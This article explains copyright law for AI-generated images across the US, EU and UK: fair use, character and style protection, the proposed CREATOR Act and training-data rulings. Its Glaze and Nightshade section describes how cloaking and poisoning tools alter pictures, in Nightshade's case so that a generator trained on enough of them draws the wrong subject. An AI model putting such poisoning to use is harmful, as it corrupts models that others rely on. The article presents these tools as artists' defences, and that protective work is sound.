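In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court limited the argument that giving an image a new meaning makes copying it fair use. In 1984, *Vanity Fair* paid Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her photograph of Prince once, as a reference for an illustration by Warhol. Warhol made further versions without telling her. In 2016, the magazine's parent company paid the foundation $10,000 for one of these and paid Goldsmith nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had turned a vulnerable person into an icon. Seven of the nine justices held that a new meaning was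 not enough on its own. They considered whether and how far the purpose of the use differed from that of the original, and weighed this against the commercial nature of the use. The two pictures had substantially the same purpose, since each served as a portrait of Prince for a magazine story about him.

The majority mainly wanted to protect the owner's right to license derivative works. Most adaptations add some new meaning, and if that were enough for fair use, a film studio could adapt a novel without paying the novelist. Justice Kagan's dissent argued that the decision would hold back new art, since artists have always built on the work of others. The ruling is narrow in that the Court reviewed only the first of the four fair use factors, the purpose and character of the use.

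After *Warhol*, a designer who generates commercial illustrations has a weak fair use defence. Turning a photograph into a painting with a generator changes its look but not its purpose if both pictures would illustrate the same kind of article. Neither the use of a machine nor the effort put into the prompt helps. The third factor, the amount copied, is also difficult for a user whose picture shows a whole character. Many owners sell licences for such uses, so the fourth factor, market harm, tends to favour them as well.

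A joke is more likely to be fair use if it is about the work it copies. A cartoon that mocks a superhero's violence, for example, has a better claim than one that uses the hero to sell insurance. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a parody has to borrow from its target to make its point, whereas a satire about something else needs another reason for borrowing. In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the makers of a book that put *Star Trek* characters into the world of Dr. Seuss, because they had copied his illustrations closely and had no critical point to make about them. Users of image generators often ask for this sort of mixture.

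In the *Sedlik* case, Von Drachenberg had posted pictures on social media of herself at work with Sedlik's photograph in view. The January panel accepted that these posts were fair use, according to Mondaq. The rehearing order vacated that ruling too, so designers who post their references alongside generated work cannot rely on it.

### The European Union

*Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), summarises the court's test for infringement. A national court has to determine whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work. Whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression is irrelevant, so the test excludes total concept and feel. How original the earlier work is also doesn't matter. The CJEU used this test in *Mio/konektra*, decided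 on 4 December 2025, in which the Swedish furniture maker Asplund complained about a retailer's dining tables and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller modular system complained about a German online shop.

This can help or harm the maker of a generated image. A poster can have the same mood and colours as another without infringing if the two share no creative element, but a poster with an entirely different mood may infringe if one corner contains a recognisable part of someone's illustration. Von Drachenberg would probably have fared worse in Europe over her Miles Davis tattoo, because she traced the portrait and a different feel would not have excused her.

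The Court also confirmed that an independent creation does not infringe, but a defendant cannot rely on the mere possibility of one. The national court has to examine whether the defendant actually created the design independently.

It is unclear who has to recognise the copied elements. In *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, the copyright scholar Rosati (2025) points out that an interior designer, a lay person and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs would recognise very different things. Rosati expects "endless chaos" in litigation, including over AI outputs. That may be too pessimistic for famous characters, which nearly everybody recognises, but the uncertainty is a serious problem for a little-known illustrator whose work only other illustrators would identify.

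EU copyright law has an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. The CJEU defined pastiche on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II*. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *All you need is dialogue*, the German producer Moses Pelham had looped about two seconds of a 1977 Kraftwerk track through a hip-hop song. The definition applies to pictures as well as music. A pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic elements for an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such. The dialogue can be an overt imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement.

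The requirement of openness excludes many of the problem cases with generators. AIPPI's *Pelham II*, a commentary from an international association of intellectual property lawyers, notes that the definition rules out concealed imitation and plagiarism. If neither the designer nor the viewer realises that a picture derives from a photograph, it is hard to see a recognisable dialogue between the two. However, the Court did not require an intention to make a pastiche. It is enough that someone who knows the earlier work can recognise the pastiche. A designer who half accidentally generates an affectionate tribute to a famous film poster could therefore still have the defence.

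AIPPI also criticises the Court for leaving open how much the artist must transform the borrowed material. A generated Batman standing on a shop's price list contains new drawing but no obvious dialogue with Batman, so it probably falls outside the exception. According to the technology law blog TechnoLlama, the Court's definition may have substantial implications for generated outputs.

The CJEU has not yet ruled on its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*. A Hungarian news publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles in answers to users. Gemini retrieved the articles from the web as it composed its answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, gave an opinion on the case on 3 November 2026, but it does not bind the judges (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

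Szpunar advised that an answer may infringe the press publisher's right in two situations:

- the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall;
- the answer goes beyond the facts and reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

The provider would be responsible if such use were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against that use. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and recommended that the Court not decide them.

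The case has limited value for designers. It concerns a special right of press publishers over text, and Szpunar (2026) stresses in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that it covers only a specific subset of the issues that generative AI raises. The closest visual equivalent is an image service that finds pictures on the web and uses them as references. If the Court adopts his approach, such a service might be liable for producing a recognisable copy but not for conveying what a building looks like. An image that could replace a photographer's picture would be easier to challenge, although *Mio/konektra* does not require that a copy replace the original.

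The EU's 2001 copyright directive also bears directly on users who never saw the original. Szpunar quotes its wording, which gives authors control over "direct or indirect" reproduction by any means and in any form. This seems broad enough to cover copying through a model's weights, but the CJEU has not yet ruled on the question.

Protection for characters is less developed in Europe. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that copyright protects Pippi Longstocking as a character, but that a supermarket had not infringed it by using pictures of people dressed as Pippi, with red hair and freckles. The pictures showed too few of the features that define her in Astrid Lindgren's books. The judgment predates *Mio/konektra* and concerns a character from a book, whereas a cartoon character gives a court much more visual expression to compare.

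### The United Kingdom

British courts decide whether the defendant has copied a substantial part of the work, judging this by quality more than quantity. The CJEU's recent rulings do not bind them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026) describes UK and EU law as diverging since Brexit, particularly for applied art.

A UK judge can be stricter about photographs than an American one. In *Temple Island Collections v New English Teas* (2012), a tea company knew of a photograph showing a red London bus in front of black-and-white Houses of Parliament, and produced its own picture with the same combination. Although the company had not reproduced the photograph itself, the judge found that it had copied a substantial part of the photographer's composition and treatment of colour. An AI-generated image that combines a famous photograph's arrangement with its unusual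 colouring could therefore infringe copyright in the UK even if an American court would have excused it.

The UK statute explicitly covers indirect copying, whether or not the steps in between were themselves infringements. This helps an owner whose picture was copied into a poster through an AI generator. But the court did not test this argument in the most obvious case, Getty's suit against Stability AI, because Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs during the 2025 trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

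UK law also allows fair dealing for caricature, parody or pastiche. In a 2022 case about a dinner show with characters from the television comedy *Only Fools and Horses*, a judge held that copyright protected the character Del Boy and rejected the pastiche defence. The show had simply put those characters in a new setting.

### One brief, three posters

Suppose a children's charity wants a superhero poster for a sponsored run. The designer types "a superhero above a city at dusk" into a generator, without naming any character or artist, and the charity prints the result.

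In one version, the hero wears a red and blue suit with a web pattern and a red mask with large white eyes. This is Spider-Man, and the poster probably infringes in all three jurisdictions. In the United States, the copyright owner would have little trouble proving access, since the designer has almost certainly seen the character and her generator learned from pictures of him. Spider-Man easily meets the conditions in *Towle*, so the new pose and skyline make no difference. The designer's neutral prompt may show that she didn't intend to copy, but infringement doesn't require intent.

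Fair use would probably fail too. The charity's good cause helps somewhat under the first factor, but the poster uses Spider-Man to attract attention and doesn't comment on him. Film studios license characters for this purpose. An EU court would find his costume recognisable, and the poster lacks the creative dialogue with the comics needed for a pastiche. A UK court would very likely find that the costume is a substantial part of the artwork.

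The generator might instead produce a near-copy of a photograph the designer has never seen, showing a woman in a home-made costume crouching on a particular rooftop with the evening light behind her. If the pose, angle, light and background all match, an American court could infer copying from the similarity alone, and the photographer could support the inference by showing that the picture was in the training data. The poster would probably infringe, and the charity's fair use argument would be no better than it was for Spider-Man. The poster would probably infringe in the EU and the UK as well, where the designer would have to explain how such a close match could be an accident.

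The answer is less certain if the generator has turned the photograph into a flat-coloured illustration with a different background. In California, a jury could decide that the illustration has a different concept and feel, as the *Sedlik* jury did, and the photographer would have little chance on appeal under the current test. An EU court would ignore the difference in feel and look for the photographer's creative choices in the illustration. If the crouch, the angle and the backlighting are still recognisable together, the illustration probably infringes in the EU. If only the crouch remains, it probably does not infringe anywhere, because copyright does not protect a pose on its own.

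In the third version, a muscular figure in a plain green cape and simple mask stands on a ledge. Capes, masks and muscles are stock features of superheroes, and courts treat them as ideas that anyone may use. The poster probably doesn't infringe in any of the three jurisdictions, even though the generator learned what a superhero looks like from thousands of protected comics.

Still, the designer can't be sure that the green-caped figure is generic. It may be the hero of a small publisher's comic that she doesn't know. The poster doesn't infringe if the resemblance is a coincidence. But if the generator learned the figure from that comic, and the copied features are specific enough, the poster infringes just as the Spider-Man version does, even though she couldn't have known this from the picture.

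## Can a style be copied freely?

A style can mostly be copied freely, because copyright in the United States, the EU, the UK and China does not protect style itself. A designer may generate a poster in the manner of a living illustrator as long as it doesn't copy protected expression from her pictures. Selling the poster under the illustrator's name is much riskier, because trade mark and related laws may apply. A bill in the US Congress would give artists a right against AI imitations of their style, but it has not passed.

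### Where style turns into expression

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1 Digital Replicas Report* (July 2024) explains that U.S. law treats a style as an idea, not expression, because it is a way of making pictures rather than a picture. The report adds that the boundaries of a style are hard to define without referring to a particular work. The law professor Pamela Samuelson told the Office that a style is far too abstract to protect if people can identify it only by looking at several works together. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works?* (2026) describes a similar position in the UK, the EU and China, where a copyright owner will struggle to prove infringement unless the new image is substantially similar to a particular earlier work.

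Style can still matter when a court compares two specific pictures. Saul Steinberg's 1976 *New Yorker* cover shows a few Manhattan blocks in detail, with the rest of the world shrinking behind them. Columbia Pictures later advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that showed the view east from Manhattan in the same manner. In 1987 a federal court in New York treated style as one ingredient of expression and held that the poster infringed. Steinberg didn't own the idea of a New Yorker's view of the world, but the poster shared his layout, his spiky lettering and even details of individual buildings.

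Courts can disagree about whether a claim concerns a style or specific works. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a claim by the maker of twistable sculptures against the clothing chain Aritzia, which had put similar chrome sculptures in its shop windows. "Style, no matter how creative, is an idea," the judge wrote, in a line the Copyright Office quotes. The Ninth Circuit revived the claim in January 2025, treating it as a claim about specific sculptures built from identical curved tubes.

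Suppose an illustrator paints foxes in teal and orange with a dry brush. Anyone may use the palette, the brushwork and foxes in general. But if the same fox appears in all her books, with a torn ear and a yellow raincoat, copyright may protect it as a character. Copyright also protects a composition she repeats, such as the fox seen from above on a spiral staircase, in each picture that contains it. Putting her name in a prompt makes a generator more likely to copy the character or composition, because the captions of her best-known pictures probably contain her name too. Using a generator fine-tuned on her drawings is even riskier.

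### Greg Rutkowski

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, its users found that adding his name to a prompt gave their pictures a polished, painterly look, as MIT Technology Review reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* used the prompt-search website Lexica to estimate that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts, roughly ten times the figure for Picasso, van Gogh or Leonardo. According to PC Gamer, Rutkowski later claimed that his name had been used more than 400,000 times and complained that the imitations were burying his own work.

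He had little legal recourse against most of these users, because a new image of a dragon in his style does not copy any of his paintings. He could have sued over an image that closely followed a particular painting, but he would have had to find it first.

Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work. In November 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and his name stopped having much effect in prompts. Willison (2022) attributed this to a new text encoder. Dupré reported in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that someone then made a generator specifically to imitate Rutkowski. Stability AI could not have prevented this, because the public can download Stable Diffusion's weights.

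### The Studio Ghibli images

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days, users were turning family photographs and internet memes into pictures that resembled the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one of these pictures his profile picture. Creative Bloq reported that ChatGPT's weekly users had risen by 11%. GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* describes a cartoon-style picture of a crying Dominican woman that the White House posted on 28 March.

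According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), OpenAI's technical paper said that its image generator would refuse requests for the style of a living artist, but the company added that it permitted "broader studio styles". This distinction is hard to apply to Ghibli, whose look owes a great deal to Miyazaki, a living artist. The filter was also inconsistent. In tests reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, some Ghibli requests produced copyright warnings and others produced pictures.

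*Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) points out that Miyazaki was responding to a demonstration of AI animation in 2016 when he said he was "utterly disgusted". Many posts quoted the remark as being about AI art.

Copyright gave Studio Ghibli no claim to soft colours, round faces and painted clouds, but the studio would have had a good claim over pictures that included Totoro or another of its characters. For many of the converted pictures, the more obvious copyright problem was the photograph the user had uploaded. A Ghibli-style version of a well-known meme is an adaptation of somebody's photograph, and the photographer could object even though the studio couldn't. In October 2025 CODA, a Japanese trade group whose members include the studio, asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator on members' works without permission.

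### Names, looks and reputations

An artist without a copyright claim may still have a legal claim if somebody uses her name or makes buyers think she was involved. The main US statute is the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark law, which allows her to sue for false endorsement if a commercial use of her name is likely to confuse people about whether she made or approved a product. She doesn't need a registered trade mark. A shop that sells generated pictures as "Greg Rutkowski prints" would be an obvious target. Confusion is much harder to prove if a designer types Rutkowski's name into a prompt and customers never see it. The law professor Geddes argues that trade mark law is well suited to misattributed AI works, because an artist's name helps buyers tell authentic works from imitations.

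The Lanham Act also covers trade dress, the distinctive look of a product or its packaging. This protection comes closest to covering a style. The look must tell buyers who made the product, and it must not be functional. In *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha International* (1992), a federal court in New York temporarily stopped sales of pictures that resembled Itzchak Tarkay's paintings of women in cafés. Few illustrators are well enough known for buyers to identify them by the look of their work, and a style that changes from one commission to the next is hard to define. In August 2024, a California judge let false endorsement and trade dress claims against Midjourney go forward in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a class action that Rutkowski had joined.

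The British equivalent is passing off, which requires an established reputation, a misrepresentation and resulting damage. UK law also gives people a right not to be falsely named as the author of a work. The politician Alan Clark won on both grounds in 1998 against a newspaper that published spoof diaries under his name and photograph, although the real writer's name appeared above them. A publisher that labelled a generated cover with an illustrator's name could face the same claims. The US has a similar right, but only for the few kinds of work that its moral rights law covers.

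Other moral rights are less useful against imitation. An artist has no right to be credited for a new picture in her style, because it is not her work. DLA Piper suggests that an output close to an existing work could infringe these rights, but it knew of no such case in the UK, the EU or China.

American states also recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Bette Midler won such a case in 1988 after Ford hired a singer to imitate her voice in a commercial. The Copyright Office thinks this right could protect a style that the public closely identifies with one person. But the rulings it cites concern performers and athletes, and the rulings conflict. A Texas court treated a singer's performing style as part of his identity, while a New York court read its state's law as excluding performing style. Federal copyright law may also block the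 claim. In 2008 a Michigan judge rejected a band's claim to its "distinctive sound" because the sound was that of a copyrighted song. An illustrator who relied on the look of her pictures could face the same objection.

The Federal Trade Commission told the Copyright Office that mimicking a creator's style may be unfair competition or a deceptive practice, especially when it deceives consumers or exploits the creator's reputation. Only the Commission can enforce the federal law against these practices, so an artist would have to persuade it to act. French law is more generous to artists because its doctrine of parasitism can apply to a business that profits from another's investment and reputation, even if no customer is confused.

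### How closely generators imitate named artists

In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "Artwork from" each of 70 living digital artists. CLIP, an image classifier, matched 81.0% of the images to the right artist from 73 labels, compared with 8.6% when the researchers used random names and 1.4% for guessing. The result was almost the same for the 250 artists with the most images in the training data. This is good evidence that artists' names had a strong and specific effect on the images, but weaker evidence of a resemblance that people would notice, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret prompts.

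In their second experiment, the researchers compared the images with one real picture by each artist and found a significant match for 63 of the 70 artists. But 16 also matched when the researchers assigned the real pictures to artists at random, so the test seems to find matches too easily.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images a generator needs before it can imitate an artist. For two sets of 400 artists, they generated 1,000 images per artist and looked for the number of training images at which resemblance to the real works jumped. In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, this was about 112 images for classical artists and 198 for modern ones. In version 2.1, the figures were 185 and 241. An illustrator with thirty pictures online may therefore be safe from people who prompt a generator with the illustrator's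 name, but not from someone who fine-tunes a generator on those pictures.

Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* that including an artist's name in a prompt often had little or no effect in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. These models may still be able to imitate a style if the user describes it. In the older generators they studied, a name had less effect in long prompts than in short ones.

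Researchers usually measure imitation with a score from Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers that describes its style, and software compares the lists. Verma and colleagues used this score too. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked whether it can tell artists apart, using 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists. For each artist, he calculated

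g = w − c

where w is the median similarity between the artist's own works, and c is the median similarity between those works and the works of the closest other artist. If g is negative, the score rates another artist's pictures as closer to the artist's work than the artist's own pictures are to each other. This happened for 20 of the 89. The score confuses the Russian landscape painters Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin, for instance.

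Frochte then had four recent generators, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2, imitate eight of the painters. For the four painters with a positive g, the score matched 88 of 95 generated images to the right artist. For the four with a negative g, it matched one of 92. It also matched only two of 24 genuine works by the second group, so the failures come mainly from the score, not the generators.

A high score can also mislead. All the images generated with Goya's name matched Goya, but so did all 18 that Frochte generated without it, because the software classified any etching as Goya. The Dutch portraitist Frans Hals is a better test. With his name in the prompt, 16 of 18 images matched him, compared with 10 of 18 without it. So the name seems to matter, though the sample is small and the study covers only painters who died long ago. If a lawyer offers such a score as proof of imitation,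 the other side is likely to ask how the artist's genuine works score.

### Is a generator just another imitator?

Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that style should remain free for later artists to build on. Artists have always learned by imitating each other, and if one painter had owned Impressionism, the others would have needed permission to use it. Artists' groups reply that a human imitator needs years of practice and can make only so many pictures. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, says in *AI Imitating Artist ‘Style’ Drives Call to Rethink Copyright Law* that nobody could imitate personal styles so well and so cheaply before. He thinks lesser-known creators are particularly at risk.

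The historical argument is a convincing reason not to let anyone own a style outright. Such a right would also bind human illustrators, and an established artist or a large company could use it against newcomers. But the argument doesn't show that imitation by a generator is harmless, because the artists it refers to worked slowly and usually developed styles of their own.

The argument about scale needs better evidence than it usually gets. A count of 93,000 prompts does not show how many commissions Rutkowski lost, and many of those users were probably just trying a free tool and would never have hired him. A better example comes from an anonymous artist, who told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of her style. An art director looking for her portfolio would have seen the imitation first.

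The clearest difference is the use of names. Human artists seldom announce whom they are imitating, whereas 25.5% of the 10,000 Midjourney prompts that Su and colleagues sampled named at least one artist. Many of those artists may be long dead, so the figure doesn't measure harm to living ones. But a prompt that names an illustrator is unusually good evidence that the user meant to imitate her. A narrow rule against deliberate imitation for profit is therefore more workable for AI images than it would have been for hand-made pictures.

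### The CREATOR Act

The U.S. Congress' *CREATOR Act* (2026) takes this narrower approach. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 June 2026. It would give visual artists a new federal right, separate from copyright, against what it calls stylistic impersonation. An image would count if it met two conditions:

1. someone used an AI system with the intention of imitating the visual characteristics that the public associates with a particular artist;
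2. the image reproduces a combination of those characteristics in a way that is likely either to mislead viewers about its source or to affect the market for the artist's work.

The second condition goes well beyond trade mark law, because an effect on the market would be enough even if nobody was misled. Imitation by hand would remain legal, as would parody, criticism and general influence. The right would last for the artist's life, and the heirs could keep renewing it for up to 50 years afterwards. Courts could award $10,000 to $100,000 for each work that a business intentionally exploited, and up to $150,000 for wilful violations.

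Under the bill, an agency that generated a poster "in the style of" a living illustrator and sold it to a client would risk liability. Leaving her name out of the prompt might not help, because a description of her distinctive characteristics can also identify her. Companies that run general-purpose generators would be liable only if they had both set up the system to imitate a particular artist and advertised that it could. Studio Ghibli could not claim as an artist, because the bill defines an artist as a human being, but a studio could acquire the right from an artist. The bill covers only still images.

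Adobe, which sells its own image generator, supports the bill. Adobe argues in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) that AI can automate imitation at a scale and speed unlike traditional artistic influence. The exemption for general-purpose tools would also suit Adobe.

Critics think the bill is too vague. James Grimmelmann told Mak (2026), in *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic*, that "style" can mean either features common to a genre or features that make a work recognisably someone's own, and a court would have to separate the two. Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property's *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) offers a possible model in the US protection of buildings, which covers a building's overall form and the arrangement of its elements. But a style, unlike a building, extends over many works. The bill would also do least for the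 artists Brauneis worries about most, since an unknown illustrator can't easily show that the public associates certain features with her.

The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. In June 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a different bill, the NO FAKES Act (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). That act concerns unauthorised AI replicas of real people, so it would help illustrators against copies of their faces but not against imitations of their drawings.

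### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists try to protect their pictures with software. *Glaze* (2023) presents a tool from the University of Chicago that makes small changes, called a cloak, to a picture before the artist posts it. The tool first produces a version of the picture in a very different style. It then slightly changes the original so that a network's internal description of it resembles that version, while limiting how much a person would notice. A charcoal portrait might still look like charcoal to a person but be represented in the network as an abstract painting. Anyone who fine-tunes a generator on enough cloaked pictures should get images in the wrong style.

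The Glaze team tested the tool on Stable Diffusion and showed the results to working artists. Glaze disrupted imitation in more than 92% of cases, and in more than 85% when the imitator took countermeasures. It can't protect pictures that somebody downloaded before Glaze was applied.

The same group's second tool, Nightshade, is meant to damage the training itself. It alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that it looks like a cat to the network, although the caption is still "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The researchers found that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. So few are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one subject. The group intended Nightshade to deter developers who ignore artists' requests not to train on their work.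 Later research has weakened the protection both tools offer.

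## Was the training lawful, and does that affect the user?

No American court has decided whether developers may train image generators on copyrighted pictures without permission. Two judges in California have allowed training in cases about books, and an appeals court in Philadelphia has ruled against a company that trained a legal search engine. A lawsuit by visual artists will not reach its main hearing until September 2027. Courts in London, Munich and Hamburg have answered narrower questions.

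An image that copies nobody's protected expression does not infringe just because the developer trained the generator unlawfully. But a designer who uses that generator could lose access to it, and a studio that trains or runs a model itself takes on some of the developer's risk.

### Two rulings about books

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on the training of language models, which learn from text much as image generators learn from pictures. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

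Judge William Alsup held that the training itself was fair use. He called its purpose "exceedingly transformative", because the model learned from the books to write something different. He weighed the books' creative nature in the authors' favour. Anthropic had copied whole books, but he accepted that training needed that much text and noted that the public never received the copies. He also found that Claude's writing did not harm the market for the books in a way that copyright law recognises.

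Keeping the pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, and Anthropic later settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama, a model Meta had trained on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because of gaps in the authors' evidence. They argued that Llama could repeat their books, yet nobody could make it produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They also claimed lost licence fees, but he thought this argument was circular, because an owner can charge for a use only if the user needs permission. He thought they had neglected a stronger argument, market dilution,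 and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Developers of image generators may have more trouble than Anthropic did. Alsup stressed that the authors did not claim that Claude gave users infringing copies, and said the case would have been different if they had. Sony's tests showed that image generators do give users recognisable characters. But developers collected most of their pictures from public web pages, not pirate libraries, so the part of the ruling that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion may not apply to them.

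### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, was the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. On 29 September 2026 it ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up whose search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

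A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, and the trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of those headnotes. Ross argued that its use was fair use.

The appeals court disagreed. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

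Mills reports that the court also found that a market for licensing headnotes as AI training material "is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to anyone for this purpose, but the court thought it enough that the company was training its own AI products on them. This conflicts with both California rulings, in which Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences.

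The reasoning on licences could help picture owners a great deal, because Getty sells a generator trained on its own library, just as Thomson Reuters trained its own tools on headnotes, and stock agencies already license pictures to AI developers. The case should also worry developers because Ross lost even though its search engine never showed anyone a headnote. It returned only passages from judges' opinions, which anyone is free to use. An image generator produces pictures that can compete with those it was trained on, and sometimes reproduces them.

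There are also good reasons to think the ruling won't apply to image generators. Ross built a substitute for one product, whereas people use image generators for holiday cards, film storyboards and many other things. Ross's tool created no new expression, so the court did not have to weigh the value of new works made by users. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case. Their ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, where the artists' case is pending.

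Rightsholders and their opponents read the decision differently. Madigan, of the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, thinks it should worry generative AI companies, as the title of *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) indicates. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection matters less for pictures, because an artist usually has many ways to paint a lighthouse. Ross has said it will ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) from PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

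### Market dilution

Copyright owners have always been able to complain that a copy took their sales. Market dilution is the broader complaint that AI outputs flood the market and reduce the value of human-made works, even if no single output copies anything. For example, a photographer might earn her living from stock pictures of lighthouses. If a generator trained on them can make a lighthouse picture for any travel agency for a few cents, her sales could collapse without any of those pictures resembling hers.

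Chhabria read the fourth fair use factor, market harm, as covering dilution. He thought ordinary romance or spy novels would be more exposed to it than books by famous authors. If the same holds for pictures, generic spot illustrations and stock photographs are more at risk than the work of a well-known painter.

The U.S. Copyright Office took the same position in its 2025 report on training, which does not bind judges, while admitting that it was in "uncharted territory". It added that imitation of a creator's style, made possible by training on her work, could harm her market even if no output was substantially similar to a particular picture. Copyright does not protect style, but under this theory an illustrator could use imitations of hers as evidence against the developer, though not against the user who made them.

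Alsup rejected the theory, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. In his view, copyright exists to encourage new works and should not prevent competition from works that copy nothing. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

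The theory also faces organised opposition in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, November 2026) describes a brief that Authors Alliance filed opposing the theory. Authors Alliance warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If large numbers of lawful competitors count against fair use, someone could one day use the same argument against a search engine or a new kind of camera. Outsiders supporting one side or the other filed 55 more submissions.

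Causation may be the harder problem for artists. A developer could argue that a generator trained only on freely licensed pictures would have flooded the market just as badly. CommonCanvas, which was trained this way and performed about as well as an older version of Stable Diffusion, gives that argument some support. But the argument also suggests that the developer never needed the copyrighted pictures, which weakens its case that the amount it copied was justified.

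| Source of the view | Lost fees for training licences | Dilution by competing AI works |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Alsup, *Bartz* (June 2025) | Does not count | Does not count |
| Judge Chhabria, *Kadrey* (June 2025) | Does not count | Counts, but the authors had too little evidence |
| U.S. Copyright Office (May 2025) | Counts where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop | Counts |
| Third Circuit, *Ross* (September 2026) | Counts | Not at issue, since Ross's tool wrote nothing new |

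### A ruling on song lyrics may come next

*Concord v. Anthropic*, in the same California court, concerns song lyrics. In March 2026, Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

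Anthropic replied in April that training is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). If courts accept the second argument, a copyright owner whose picture turns up in an output would have more reason to sue the designer who typed the prompt.

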